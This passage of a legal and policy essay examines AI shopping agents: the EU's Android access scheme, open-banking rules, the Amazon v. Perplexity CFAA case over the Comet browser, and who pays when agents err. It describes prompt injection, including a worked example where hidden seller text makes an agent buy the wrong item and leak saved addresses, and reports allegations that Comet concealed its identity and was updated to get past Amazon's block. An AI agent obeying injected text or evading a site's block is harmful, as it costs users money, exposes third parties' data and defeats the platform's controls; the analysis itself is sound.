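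The scheme might also fail because nobody uses it. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a critical commentary on the decision, predicts that the big AI companies won't build special versions of their assistants just for Android in the EU. It notes that Apple had to allow other companies' browser engines on iPhones in the EU, and no company has released one. It also suggests that Google could remove Gemini's special abilities from European phones instead of sharing them. The browser comparison is a fair warning, though an assistant that can already operate apps on computers probably needs less new work than a browser engine. The commentary claims that Google isn't allowed to check rival assistants, but the certification scheme contradicts this.

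### What open banking did

German banks had a similar dispute with online payment services before AI agents existed. Services such as Sofort let shoppers pay directly from their bank accounts by typing their banking PIN and a one-time code into the service's page. The banks' standard terms prohibited this, and the banks cited security as the reason. In 2016 the German competition authority found that the terms unlawfully restricted competition. It accepted that the banks had an interest in security, but held that these rules weren't a necessary part of a consistent security policy.

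The EU then wrote the terms of access into law with its second payment services directive, PSD2, which has applied since January 2018. A company that wants to read people's bank accounts or start payments for them must get approval from a national authority, carry insurance, and identify itself to each bank with a digital certificate. In return, the bank must give it access when a customer asks, and can't require a contract first. The companies have little reason to hide, because identifying themselves gives them the right to access the accounts.

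Under Article 68 of PSD2, a bank may refuse a payment initiation or account information company access to a customer's account only for "objectively justified and duly evidenced reasons" relating to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that company. The bank must tell the customer why, normally before it refuses, and must restore access once the reason is gone. It must also report the refusal immediately to the national authority, which examines the case. A bank therefore can't exclude a whole type of service because it seems risky. It needs evidence about the particular company, and that evidence is reviewed by an authority that doesn't compete with the company.

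Banks found other ways to make access difficult. In 2020 the European Banking Authority had to spell out that some practices were unlawful obstacles, such as making customers type in their account numbers by hand or confirm their identity more often than necessary. When the Commission reviewed PSD2 in 2023, it found that open banking had only partly succeeded. The newer companies complained about unreliable interfaces, and the banks objected to paying to build them. The Commission proposed a regulation listing prohibited obstacles, and EU lawmakers reached a provisional agreement on it in November 2025.

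National authorities seem to have published little about the refusals that banks report, so it is hard to say how often banks cited fraud or how often they were right. The experience suggests that a strict rule on refusals isn't enough if the platform can still make the permitted route unpleasant to use. Britain did somewhat better by ordering its nine largest banks to pay for a common technical standard and a body to run it. By mid-2025, about 15 million people and businesses there were using open banking.

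In the United States, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued its own open-banking rule in October 2024. A bank could refuse a company access on security grounds, but only if the refusal related to a specific risk and the bank treated other companies the same way. The rule also prohibited banks from charging for access. Banks sued as soon as it came out. In 2025, under new leadership, the bureau asked the court to strike the rule down, then decided to rewrite it. That October a federal judge in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished the rewrite. JPMorgan Chase had told the companies that collect account data for financial apps that it would start charging them, and by November 2025 the companies responsible for most of the requests it receives had agreed to pay.

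The European model suits shopping agents better than assistants that read other people's messages, because a shop can usually refund an agent's mistakes. Evidence of fraud by a particular company comes only after the company has harmed someone, so a test before access, like the one planned for Android, is better for those assistants.

No public authority licenses AI agents the way national authorities approve payment companies, so a shop can't assume that anyone has checked an agent's maker. But a shop could follow the rest of Article 68 without a licensing system. If that article had covered eBay when Muse lost access to the site, eBay would have had to tell the customer why the daily list of watches had stopped and show an authority its evidence against Muse.

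## Whose permission counts, the user's or the platform's

In the EU, a bank must let a licensed payment company into a customer's account when the customer asks it to. US law gives shoppers no such right, so American courts have had to consider whether an AI agent is trespassing if it signs in to a customer's account at the customer's request, for example to reorder dishwasher tablets, after the shop has told the agent's maker to stay out.

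The CFAA, which Amazon used against Perplexity, is the closest thing the United States has to a trespass law for computers. It makes unauthorised access a crime and lets a victim who loses at least $5,000 in a year sue the intruder. The computer's owner doesn't need a good reason to refuse permission. In a competition case, a powerful platform that excludes a rival's agent may have to defend its safety reason. But if the CFAA lets the platform overrule a customer who has given the agent permission, the platform can exclude that agent by sending a letter refusing access, and no court has to ask whether the safety reason is a pretext.

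### Earlier cases on permission

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. During a 2008 promotion, it sent invitations to its users' Facebook friends with the users' consent. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its network addresses, and Power switched to new ones. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that Power had violated the CFAA by carrying on after the letter. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) draws from the case the general rule that a platform can withdraw an outside company's access even if users chose to share their logins with that company.

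In Facebook v. Power Ventures, the judges compared Facebook to a bank. A customer lends a friend the key to a safe deposit box, and the friend arrives carrying a shotgun. The bank may throw the friend out and forbid any return, even though the customer gave permission. The bank has an obvious reason to object to a shotgun, but the rule didn't require Facebook to show that Power was dangerous. The example therefore makes the rule look more reasonable than it is.

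In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the same court considered pages that anyone can see. The company hiQ copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to quit, and LinkedIn told it to stop. The judges held that hiQ had probably not violated the CFAA, because a public page needs no permission that LinkedIn could withdraw. They also doubted LinkedIn's privacy reason, since LinkedIn sold recruiters a tool that alerted them to changes in people's profiles without those people knowing. They could apply this version of the equal-treatment test because they had to weigh both companies' interests before granting an injunction. But hiQ later lost on LinkedIn's contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment.

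Between those two rulings, the US Supreme Court narrowed the CFAA in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had used his valid login to look up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not violated the CFAA because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, the Court warned that punishing every breach of a website's terms would criminalise "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity".

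An agent that compared tablet prices on public pages ran little risk under the CFAA, but one that signed in to a customer's account looked much more like Power Ventures, particularly after the shop had told the agent's maker to stop.

### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company's chief executive that it would not allow Perplexity's AI products in its store, according to Judge Milan Smith's appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026). Perplexity released Comet anyway, and the browser's assistant began shopping in the store.

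On 19 August 2025 Amazon put up a technical barrier to keep Comet out of customers' accounts. Amazon alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, and that a Perplexity executive had denied that Comet was "agentic" (doing things for the user), although the company advertised it that way. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* also reports that Amazon contacted Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, twice in September and sent a formal letter on 31 October.

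The dispute centered on the user-agent string, a short text that identifies a browser to each site it visits. Perplexity chose not to use one that would reveal when its assistant was active. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly changed the string after Amazon first blocked the assistant. If it did, that looks bad for Perplexity, even though Amazon had already said it would not admit the assistant.

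Amazon sued Perplexity in early November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law, calling the company an intruder whose trespass "involves code rather than a lockpick". *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) reproduces the passage.

The trial judge, Maxine Chesney, first called the question close, then ordered Perplexity on 9 March 2026 to keep Comet's agent out of Amazon's customer accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet entered those accounts with the customer's permission but without Amazon's, and she treated Amazon's refusal as decisive, as the *Power Ventures* judges had treated Facebook's. She also found that Amazon had lost well over $5,000, counting the hours its employees had spent on tools to detect and block Comet. On that reasoning, a platform could meet the CFAA's loss threshold through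 the staff time it spends on keeping an agent out.

Chesney's order was short, and the lawyer Kieran McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called it "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to AI agents. It never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week and the Ninth Circuit then suspended it during the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

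On 4 August the three appeals judges threw out the order. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case went back to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals judges something that its own servers contradicted (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026).

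### Why the user is the one who enters

To win under the part of the CFAA it relied on, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer (nearly any computer connected to the internet) without authorisation, that it obtained information by doing so, and that the loss was at least $5,000. The appeals judges ruled only on access, holding that Amazon would probably fail to show that Perplexity had accessed its computers at all.

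Smith starts with the wording of the law, which punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, meaning a person or a company. Comet's assistant is software, so it is legally a tool, and the court had to decide who was using it to get in.

In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court said that "access" means entering a computer system or part of it, such as a folder or database. The court in Amazon's case against Perplexity therefore looked at which computer exchanges data with Amazon's. With Comet, only the user's own computer does. Perplexity's servers receive the assistant's screenshots and reply with the next step, such as a button to click, but they never contact Amazon's.

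Smith concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity does not enter them just by receiving screenshots and sending back instructions.

The judges therefore never reached the question of whose permission counts. Amazon lets its customers into their own accounts, and if the customer is the only one who enters, Perplexity needs no permission of its own. *Power Ventures* still applies to a company that enters an account itself. Smith wrote that the judges in that case had assumed without discussion that Power had accessed Facebook, and had focused on authorisation.

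Perplexity compared Comet to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in a customer's address and card details without making Apple a visitor to the shop. Amazon replied that Safari doesn't decide what to click, while Perplexity's servers direct each of the assistant's moves. Amazon had a point. If a criminal takes control of someone's laptop and uses it to break into a company's database, the criminal's own computer never contacts the database, yet hardly anyone would call the laptop's owner the intruder. So the path of the data isn't enough to decide who is visiting the shop. It also matters that the Comet user, unlike the laptop's owner, chose the task and switched the assistant on.

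The court acknowledged that its precedents didn't quite fit. In 2022 a trial court had cleared BrandTotal, whose browser extension recorded pages that Facebook had already sent to users. Comet's assistant does more than record pages, but less than Power's software if, as the judges understood *Power Ventures*, Power itself reached Facebook's servers.

The judges also cited the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even when a company sues under the CFAA, because the CFAA is mainly a criminal law. Smith added that if Perplexity were an intruder, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress had meant to make it a crime to shop with a browser.

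The court's answer also creates a risk for those customers. If the user is the one who enters, and Amazon has forbidden entry with an agent, Amazon could argue that the user entered without authorisation. *Van Buren* makes that argument hard to win when the user has only broken the terms of service. The outcome is less clear when a user's agent gets past a technical barrier, because the Supreme Court left open which kinds of limit count. Smith's remarks about Congress suggest that the Ninth Circuit would be reluctant to punish shoppers, but the court did not have to decide this.

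The opinion's reasoning is least developed on California's law. That law also covers anyone who "causes" a computer to be accessed without permission, and Perplexity's instructions arguably cause the assistant's visits. The court answered that the user was the person who accessed the computer or caused the access.

EFF, whose brief Smith quoted at length, welcomed the ruling as legally and technically correct. The Knight First Amendment Institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had raised a separate concern with the court. Knight Institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026) argues that Amazon's reading of the law would discourage journalists and researchers who study platforms with automated tools. Many platforms would rather not be studied, and under Amazon's reading they could threaten legal action without giving any reason.

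### Agents that run on their maker's own servers

Meta's Muse and ChatGPT's cloud browser run on computers owned by their makers. When Muse opens a customer's Amazon account, Meta's computer requests the page, holds the signed-in session and receives the response. The central fact of the August ruling is therefore missing in such cases.

Meta could still argue that the customer is the one who enters, using a computer Meta lends out. People already work on rented remote computers, and nobody thinks the company renting them out visits every website its customers open. Courts have considered a similar argument in copyright law. In 2008 an appeals court in New York held that viewers who recorded programmes on a cable company's remote machines made the copies themselves because they pressed the button. But in 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, which streamed broadcast television to subscribers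 from thousands of tiny antennas, even though each subscriber chose what to watch.

Meta's position is weaker than that of a company renting out computers, because Meta also supplies the AI model that decides where to click. If a court found that Meta enters Amazon's computers, it would have to decide whose permission counts, and *Power Ventures* favours the platform. Amazon asked Meta to exclude its store and then blocked Muse, much as Facebook wrote to Power and then blocked its addresses.

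Perplexity's earlier shopping tool, Buy with Pro, is an easier case. According to Retail Insight Network, Amazon alleges that from November 2024 the tool placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. If so, Perplexity was the account holder and had accepted Amazon's conditions, so it could not rely on a customer's permission to enter.

Amazon may have amended its complaint to bring Comet closer to these cases. The ruling applies only to the evidence the judges had, and Smith explicitly left open whether new facts could show that Perplexity controls the assistant enough to be the one entering Amazon's servers. Evidence that Perplexity's computers contacted Amazon's would weaken the ruling more than a new legal argument could.

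The distinction between local and hosted agents is only a partial guide to safety. Keeping logins on the customer's device limits what a break-in at the maker could expose, but prompt injection works on both kinds of agent, and shops can recognise and suspend a hosted agent more easily. A maker that moves its agent to users' computers to avoid the CFAA may therefore reduce some risks while making others harder to manage.

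### How the court weighed Amazon's safety evidence

Amazon also had to show that it would probably suffer irreparable harm without an injunction. For this requirement, the court considered what Amazon stood to lose rather than whether Comet was safe, so a danger to customers counted mainly as a danger to Amazon's reputation with them.

Amazon's security evidence included warnings from several researchers, and researchers had found that Comet could obey hidden text. Smith called the argument weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Perplexity argued that the expert had not been able to fully reproduce the risks and that the company had since dealt with them. The court accepted that the assistant might pose some security risk to Amazon's store, but thought Perplexity's improvements at least partly offset Amazon's evidence.

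The court was probably too quick to discount a test on another site. Amazon's listings and reviews are also full of text written by strangers, so an attack that worked in one shop is reasonable evidence about another. Still, Amazon offered little evidence for a company that sees every order and refund. The opinion includes no figures comparing Comet's orders with orders customers placed by hand. Perplexity may share the blame, since Amazon can't easily count orders from an agent that hides its identity.

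Amazon's privacy reason got even less attention. In its October letter, Amazon (2025) pointed out that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories, while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Insurance Journal (2025) reported Perplexity's response that logins stay on the customer's device and never reach its servers. Both statements could be true, since companies often reserve more rights than they use. But Perplexity does receive screenshots, and Chesney had found that private account information reaches the company's servers. The appeals judges considered the screenshots when deciding who enters Amazon's computers, but did not separately weigh the harm to privacy.

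Amazon's third complaint was that the assistant might not choose the best price, product or delivery method. For example, Amazon wrote that Comet didn't let customers add an item to a delivery already on its way. Smith found this harm too remote. Amazon's argument resembled one from an earlier case, in which customs officers had held up goods that a company had already promised to new customers, so the damage to its reputation was obvious. Here customers had chosen the assistant themselves, and it was unclear whether they would blame Amazon for a poor choice. Kodak had made a similar claim about customers blaming it for other people's repairs. In any case, a worse delivery slot is a matter of quality, which customers can judge by trying the agent.

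The ruling is therefore little help in judging whether Amazon was right to worry. The judges decided that Amazon probably could not use anti-hacking law against Perplexity, and that its evidence of harm did not justify an injunction in the meantime. They did not consider whether blocking Comet reduced any risk, or whether a milder measure would have been enough.

### Perplexity's charge that Amazon was protecting its business

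Perplexity responded to all of this in its appeal brief by accusing Amazon of holding back a competitor to protect its advertising and its own AI products. The appeals judges noted that Amazon had launched agentic products in 2025 but did not discuss the accusation. They didn't need to, because an owner's motive doesn't matter under the CFAA. It would have been just as irrelevant if Amazon had won. Perplexity could still raise Amazon's motive in a competition case.

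One of Amazon's later complaints lends the charge some support. According to Constantin, Amazon has said that agents bypass the personalisation on its pages and show people products without considering their history. That could lead to worse choices, but personalised pages, like sponsored listings, also persuade customers to buy more.

Amazon's treatment of its own agents is more useful evidence, because outsiders can check it. Its assistant Rufus works in Amazon's own store, while Buy For Me lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app, which makes Amazon's agent the outsider in those brands' shops. After Amazon blocked Muse, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson said that applications that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect those businesses' decisions about "whether or not to participate". In January 2026, small retailers complained that Amazon had listed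 their products for Buy For Me without asking them, and Amazon replied that they could opt out.

An opt-out respects a shop's refusal, and Amazon asked Meta for the same thing. But an opt-out lets the agent in until the shop objects, and a small shop may not know there is anything to object to. Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves is easier to defend, provided Buy For Me identifies itself to every shop it visits.

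Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which need restaurants' cooperation. California had to pass a law in 2020 to require such apps to get a restaurant's agreement before taking orders for it. Lawmakers could give shops the same control over AI agents, and also decide whether a shop that sells its own agent should have to justify refusing outside agents.

### What Amazon can still do

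The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit, at an early stage of the case and only in the western states. Amazon can still detect Comet and refuse its requests, and Perplexity can apparently keep looking for ways around Amazon's blocks with little risk under the CFAA.

Smith wrote in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon did this with Muse, citing in a pop-up the Conditions of Use "to which our customers have agreed". TechSpot reported that Amazon also plans to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

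Amazon's customers have accepted its conditions, but Amazon would hardly want to sue them or close their accounts when they are trying to spend money. It would be better off bringing a contract claim against the agent's maker, but the maker may never have accepted the conditions. Amazon could instead accuse the maker of inducing customers to break them. A shop that relies on its terms, like one that relies on the CFAA, doesn't first have to prove that agents are dangerous.

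Another possible claim, trespass to chattels, covers interference with someone's property and does require evidence of harm. In 2000 a federal judge in California used it to stop Bidder's Edge, an auction comparison site, from sending about 100,000 automated requests a day to eBay. In 2003 the California Supreme Court held, in a case about a former Intel employee's mass emails, that the sender must have damaged the computers or impaired how they worked. A shop could bring such a claim if agents' traffic slowed its servers, but it would need figures to show the slowdown, and merely disliking agents would not be enough.

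Smith also left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the assistant does, a separate matter from whether it may enter, and stressed that the law would change as agents became more capable. The court's reasoning is harder to apply to an agent that needs less direction than Comet's assistant. A customer might tell an agent once to keep the kitchen stocked, and the agent might open accounts at a dozen shops over the following year, including one that had banned it. The CFAA punishes only intentional access. The customer didn't know about that visit, and the software isn't a person, so under the August reasoning perhaps nobody intentionally entered the shop's computers. Courts would then have a strong reason to look again at the company whose model chose the shop.

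## Who is liable when an agent misbehaves

Smith left open whether Perplexity must pay for harm its assistant causes, and noted that courts have decided almost nothing about responsibility for AI agents. Platforms can use this uncertainty to justify blocking. They can argue that an outside agent will eventually buy the wrong thing or leak someone's data on their site. Customers will then complain to the company named on the receipt, and a court or card network may make that company pay. Platforms can conclude that, since they can't supervise software someone else runs, they must be free to exclude it.

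Amazon has come close to this argument. Its lawyer Kaba (2025) told Perplexity in *Demand to Cease and Desist* that Comet's shopping harmed customers "and their relationships with Amazon". Kaba also mentioned the orders Perplexity placed in 2024 through accounts it managed itself, which could have made it hard for customers to return goods. Customers who had trouble with returns would presumably have called Amazon, which had no record of them as the buyer.

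When a platform says "We will be blamed," it can mean that it will lose in court, that it will pay for refunds, or that customers will think less of it. The law treats these outcomes differently.

Suppose a user asks an agent to reorder a $15 pack of dishwasher tablets from an online marketplace. The agent follows an instruction that a seller has hidden in a listing, orders a $90 box of another brand from that seller, and pastes all the user's saved delivery addresses into the order notes. One address belongs to the user's sister, who has never heard of the agent. The seller has committed fraud and owes the user and the sister compensation, but may have disappeared by the time anyone notices. The loss then has to fall on the user, the agent's maker, the company that supplied the AI model, the marketplace or the payment provider.

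### The user and the order

US law mostly rejects the argument a user might make that there is no contract because no human agreed to buy the box. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law, two parties' software can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what it did, as worded in West Virginia Code's *Automated transaction*. According to the law firm Proskauer, every state except New York has adopted the UETA, and a federal law on electronic signatures also applies.

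The UETA's drafters had in mind systems like a company computer that orders more stock when supplies run low. The owner chose the settings, so the owner intends the resulting orders in a general way. That description fits an agent reordering tablets well, but if the agent follows instructions in text written by a stranger, it is much harder to call the order the user's own.

Under Section 14, an automated order can bind the user, but other rules determine when the user can get out of the contract. *From Chatbot to Checkout*, by the data policy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, points to a UETA rule that lets individuals cancel a transaction if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error, and suggests that this protects people whose agents make mistakes. That may overstate the protection, because the rule covers errors a person makes while dealing with someone else's software, such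 as typing 1,000 instead of 100 into a shop's order form. An agent's mistake is an error by the user's own software.

The ordinary law of mistake is more useful. A buyer can generally cancel if the seller caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, so the user should be able to cancel if the seller planted the text. The user's case would be much weaker if the hidden instruction had been in a stranger's review and an honest seller had shipped the box. The UN's 2024 model law on automated contracting has a similar optional rule, which stops a party from relying on an automated system's unexpected action if that party knew, or should have known, that the other side didn't expect it.

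Shoppers in the EU seldom need these arguments. They can cancel most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they may have to pay the return postage. Shops there therefore already bear much of the cost of regretted purchases, whether the shopper or an agent placed the order.

The marketplace's terms may also leave the user with the loss. Under Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025), customers accept responsibility "for all activities that occur under your account or password", and anyone who buys from an outside seller is buying from that seller, not from Amazon. A court might not enforce every clause, but Amazon is less exposed to liability than the blame argument suggests.

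### Whether the payment was unauthorised

In the United States, customers who promptly report unauthorised payments typically lose at most $50 on a credit card and $500 on a debit card, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025). Payment law therefore protects people well against thieves, but it is difficult to decide whether a purchase is unauthorised when the customer authorised the agent that made it.

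For debit cards and bank transfers, the bank is usually not liable when a customer's AI agent makes a payment the customer didn't want. Under Regulation E, customers who give someone a card or code are responsible for what that person does with it, even if the person goes beyond what they agreed, until they tell the bank to stop. The rule was written with relatives and co-workers in mind. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a guide from the law firm Goodwin, applies it to AI agents and considers the position between customer and bank largely settled. A paper for the Consumer Bankers Association also warns that consumers may be liable for their agents' mistakes. Banks benefit from that reading, but it follows the text of the rule closely.

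Regulation E also treats a payment as unauthorised if someone obtained the card through robbery or fraud, as BankersOnline's *ATM Withdrawals* explains. If the hidden text made the agent send the card number to a criminal who then used it, the customer would have a strong claim for a refund. In the example, the agent kept the card details and made the payment itself, so the bank can argue that this was an authorised payment which the customer's helper was tricked into making, even though the customer's loss is the same. Not every lawyer expects the banks to win these disputes. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly underwrite agents' errors.

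A credit card payment counts as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which Goodwin thinks arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Customers can still dispute a purchase because they did not accept the goods or the seller did not deliver them as agreed. If the card issuer refunds the customer, it normally takes the money back from the merchant through a chargeback. Merchants with too many chargebacks can face penalties or lose the ability to take cards. Goodwin says large merchants can make the agent's maker cover these losses by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power.

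The best evidence for the blame argument is that a shop can do nothing wrong, win every lawsuit and still lose money on the order. Some customers who simply regret a purchase will also report it as a delivery failure, because an agent that buys without asking gives them less time to change their minds beforehand.

Many disputes will involve no attacker. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight exactly as instructed, but leaves the passenger one hour to clear customs and recheck a bag. The user didn't specify a minimum connection time because any human travel agent would have known to allow more.

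Card networks have begun to write rules for agents that make payments. Visa requires companies that provide these agents to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce the limits in them and keep records. According to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability*, by Chargeflow, a company that helps merchants fight chargebacks, Visa's October 2026 rules make the cardholder responsible for what a registered provider does but contain no procedure for disputes about agents. Chargeflow found no rule that makes the agent's maker liable, though American Express offers some protection against agents' errors.

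EU law puts more of the burden on payment providers. Under PSD2, the directive behind open banking, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in the agreed form. A bank that refuses a refund has to prove that the payer consented, and a record showing that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough. If the user approved $90 on the bank's own screen, the bank will probably win. If the agent paid with a stored card and no approval, the user has a better case. The bank might reply that the user was grossly negligent in giving their login to an unlicensed company, and a grossly negligent customer can lose the refund.

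Lawmakers have only begun to address the problem. In June 2026, US congressman Bill Foster asked whether the law was ready for a payment that "goes off the rails" because of an agent (Rep. Bill Foster's office, 2026). As of November, Chargeflow had found no guidance on AI agents from the US consumer finance regulator, while the UK Treasury was consulting on payments by agents.

### The agent's maker

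The agent's maker chose the model, decided when the agent asks for approval, and could have filtered the listing's text. The maker also wrote the contract with the user, and typically used it to pass the risk to the user, as Google does when it tells users they are responsible for Gemini's purchases.

Companies have also tried arguing that the software is responsible. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that passengers could claim the reduced fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. Another page on the site ruled out claims after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

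The tribunal understood Air Canada to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The airline had a duty to its customer to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also gave no good reason why customers should check one part of its website against another.

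The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning applies readily to a company whose own agent misleads its customers. It gives much weaker support for holding a shop liable for an outside agent. Air Canada was liable because the chatbot was part of its website, and Muse is not part of Amazon's website. If anything, the case gives platforms more reason to worry about their own agents, such as Rufus.

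California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*California Civil Code section 1714.46*). The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability, or show that somebody else was partly at fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow, and it is, because a victim still has to establish a ground for liability, such as negligence. The law also covers users, so a person whose agent harassed a stranger couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence.

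In the tablets case, the agent's maker would find it hard to call the attack unforeseeable when researchers have published so many similar ones. Its better defence is that US courts often refuse damages for negligence that causes only financial loss, unless the parties have a special relationship or a contract that says otherwise. Moffatt avoided this kind of problem through the law of negligent misrepresentation, which protects people who reasonably rely on what a business tells them, but an agent that buys the wrong box has not quite made a misleading statement.

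The user could argue instead that the maker was their legal agent, like a travel agent or broker, and so owed them duties of loyalty and care. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, advise companies to consider carefully whether to take on that role. Most will say in their terms that they don't. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that courts may refuse to enforce terms that put all the responsibility on users, and EU law on unfair consumer contracts gives judges a similar power. But hardly anyone will challenge those terms in court over $90.

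### The supplier of the model

Some agent makers, such as Google, use their own models. Others buy access to a model from another company, with which the user has no contract. In California, that supplier counts as a company that "developed" the AI, so it can't blame the model's autonomy either. It can argue that it published the model's weaknesses and that the agent's maker chose to let the agent spend money.

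Some models are far easier to hijack than others. A company that builds a shopping agent on a highly vulnerable model, without adding defences or asking for approval, looks more careless than the model's developer. The developer's share of the liability should grow if it advertised the model as safe for purchases or hid poor test results.

### The leaked addresses

A refund can't undo a leak of personal data such as addresses. In the EU, the GDPR applies to any company that decides why and how to process personal data, which probably includes the agent's maker. The company must protect the data and normally report a breach to the authorities within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It must also compensate people for harm unless it proves that it was in no way responsible. The user is generally exempt, because the GDPR doesn't cover purely personal or household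 activities.

The maker can't escape liability just by blaming the seller who planted the text. In 2023, after hackers published data from Bulgaria's tax agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a hacked organisation must prove its security was appropriate, and that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as harm. The model's supplier has more duties if it uses the data for its own purposes, such as training, than if it handles the data only on the maker's instructions.

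These rules help the sister as much as the user, since she doesn't need a contract with anybody. She probably won't get much compensation, though. In 2024 Germany's highest civil court suggested that about €100 could be appropriate for a person whose Facebook data was scraped. In the United States she might get nothing, because state data breach laws mainly cover data such as card numbers and passwords, and a negligence claim would usually require more harm than the exposure of an address.

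### The EU's product liability rules

Directive (EU) 2024/2853 updates the European rule that manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products, whether or not they were careless. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies put on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. An agent's maker counts as a manufacturer, and the supplier of a defective component, such as a model, can also be liable.

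Several of its provisions suit AI agents well. A manufacturer stays responsible for defects that appear after launch if it still controls the software, so it can't rely on a test that the agent passed a year earlier. An outsider's attack doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect in the product also contributed to the harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't use contracts to avoid any of these rules.

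But the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy by itself, so it wouldn't compensate the user for the box or the sister for her address. The directive would matter much more if an agent ordered the wrong medicine or deleted someone's photographs.

The proposed AI Liability Directive of 2022 might have filled part of that gap. In claims under national law, it would have made it easier to prove that a company's fault had led to an AI system's harmful output. It would also have given victims access to evidence about AI systems classed as high-risk, though shopping agents aren't on that list. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Claims for financial loss therefore depend on 27 national legal systems, and some,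 such as Germany's, limit compensation for it.

### What remains of the blame argument

The marketplace faces limited legal risk in the tablets case. Section 230, a 1996 US law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post, which would probably include the seller's hidden text. In the EU, a marketplace that hosts illegal content is usually not liable unless it learns of the content and fails to act. Consumer protection law is also hard to apply. It assumes that a person is doing the shopping, according to The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, but the seller's text deceived only a machine.

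A platform could increase its own legal exposure by promising too much about safety. US courts sometimes hold a company liable for doing a safety check carelessly when others rely on it. If Google got the final say over which assistants are safe for Android, as its security staff want, it would be more exposed to liability when an approved assistant turned out to be unsafe.

The financial part of the argument is stronger, because merchants absorb chargebacks and the cost of returns. But a shop can reduce this cost without excluding anyone by requiring its own approval screen for unusual orders. *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) advises retailers to keep copies of their pages, prices and disclosures, so that they can show what the site displayed as opposed to what an AI tool told its user. A shop would still need to know that an agent placed the order,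 and Amazon's complaint that Comet hid this is most persuasive on this point.

Nobody has shown how much customers blame a shop for the actions of an agent they chose themselves. Smith thought the evidence that Amazon had been harmed in this way was weak. A shop could find out by asking customers who complained whom they blame, and it could put the name of the agent that placed the order on each receipt.

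A platform that bears losses doesn't automatically need the right to exclude outside agents. European banks must refund unauthorised payments, including those made through an outside payment company, yet they can't refuse such a company access without evidence against it. The system works because an outside company that was responsible must compensate the bank, and the company has to prove that its own part of the transaction worked properly.

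### Ways of dividing the loss

The simplest proposal is to make the agent's maker pay whenever its agent buys something the user didn't ask for. The maker can do most to prevent the error and can spread the cost over all its users. Liability would also give it a direct reason to choose a more resistant model and to ask for approval at sensible moments. But the rule has gaps when a free, open-source agent has no company behind it, or when a user gave a careless instruction and now wants the money back. Makers would probably respond with agents that ask permission too often, and users would stop reading the requests.

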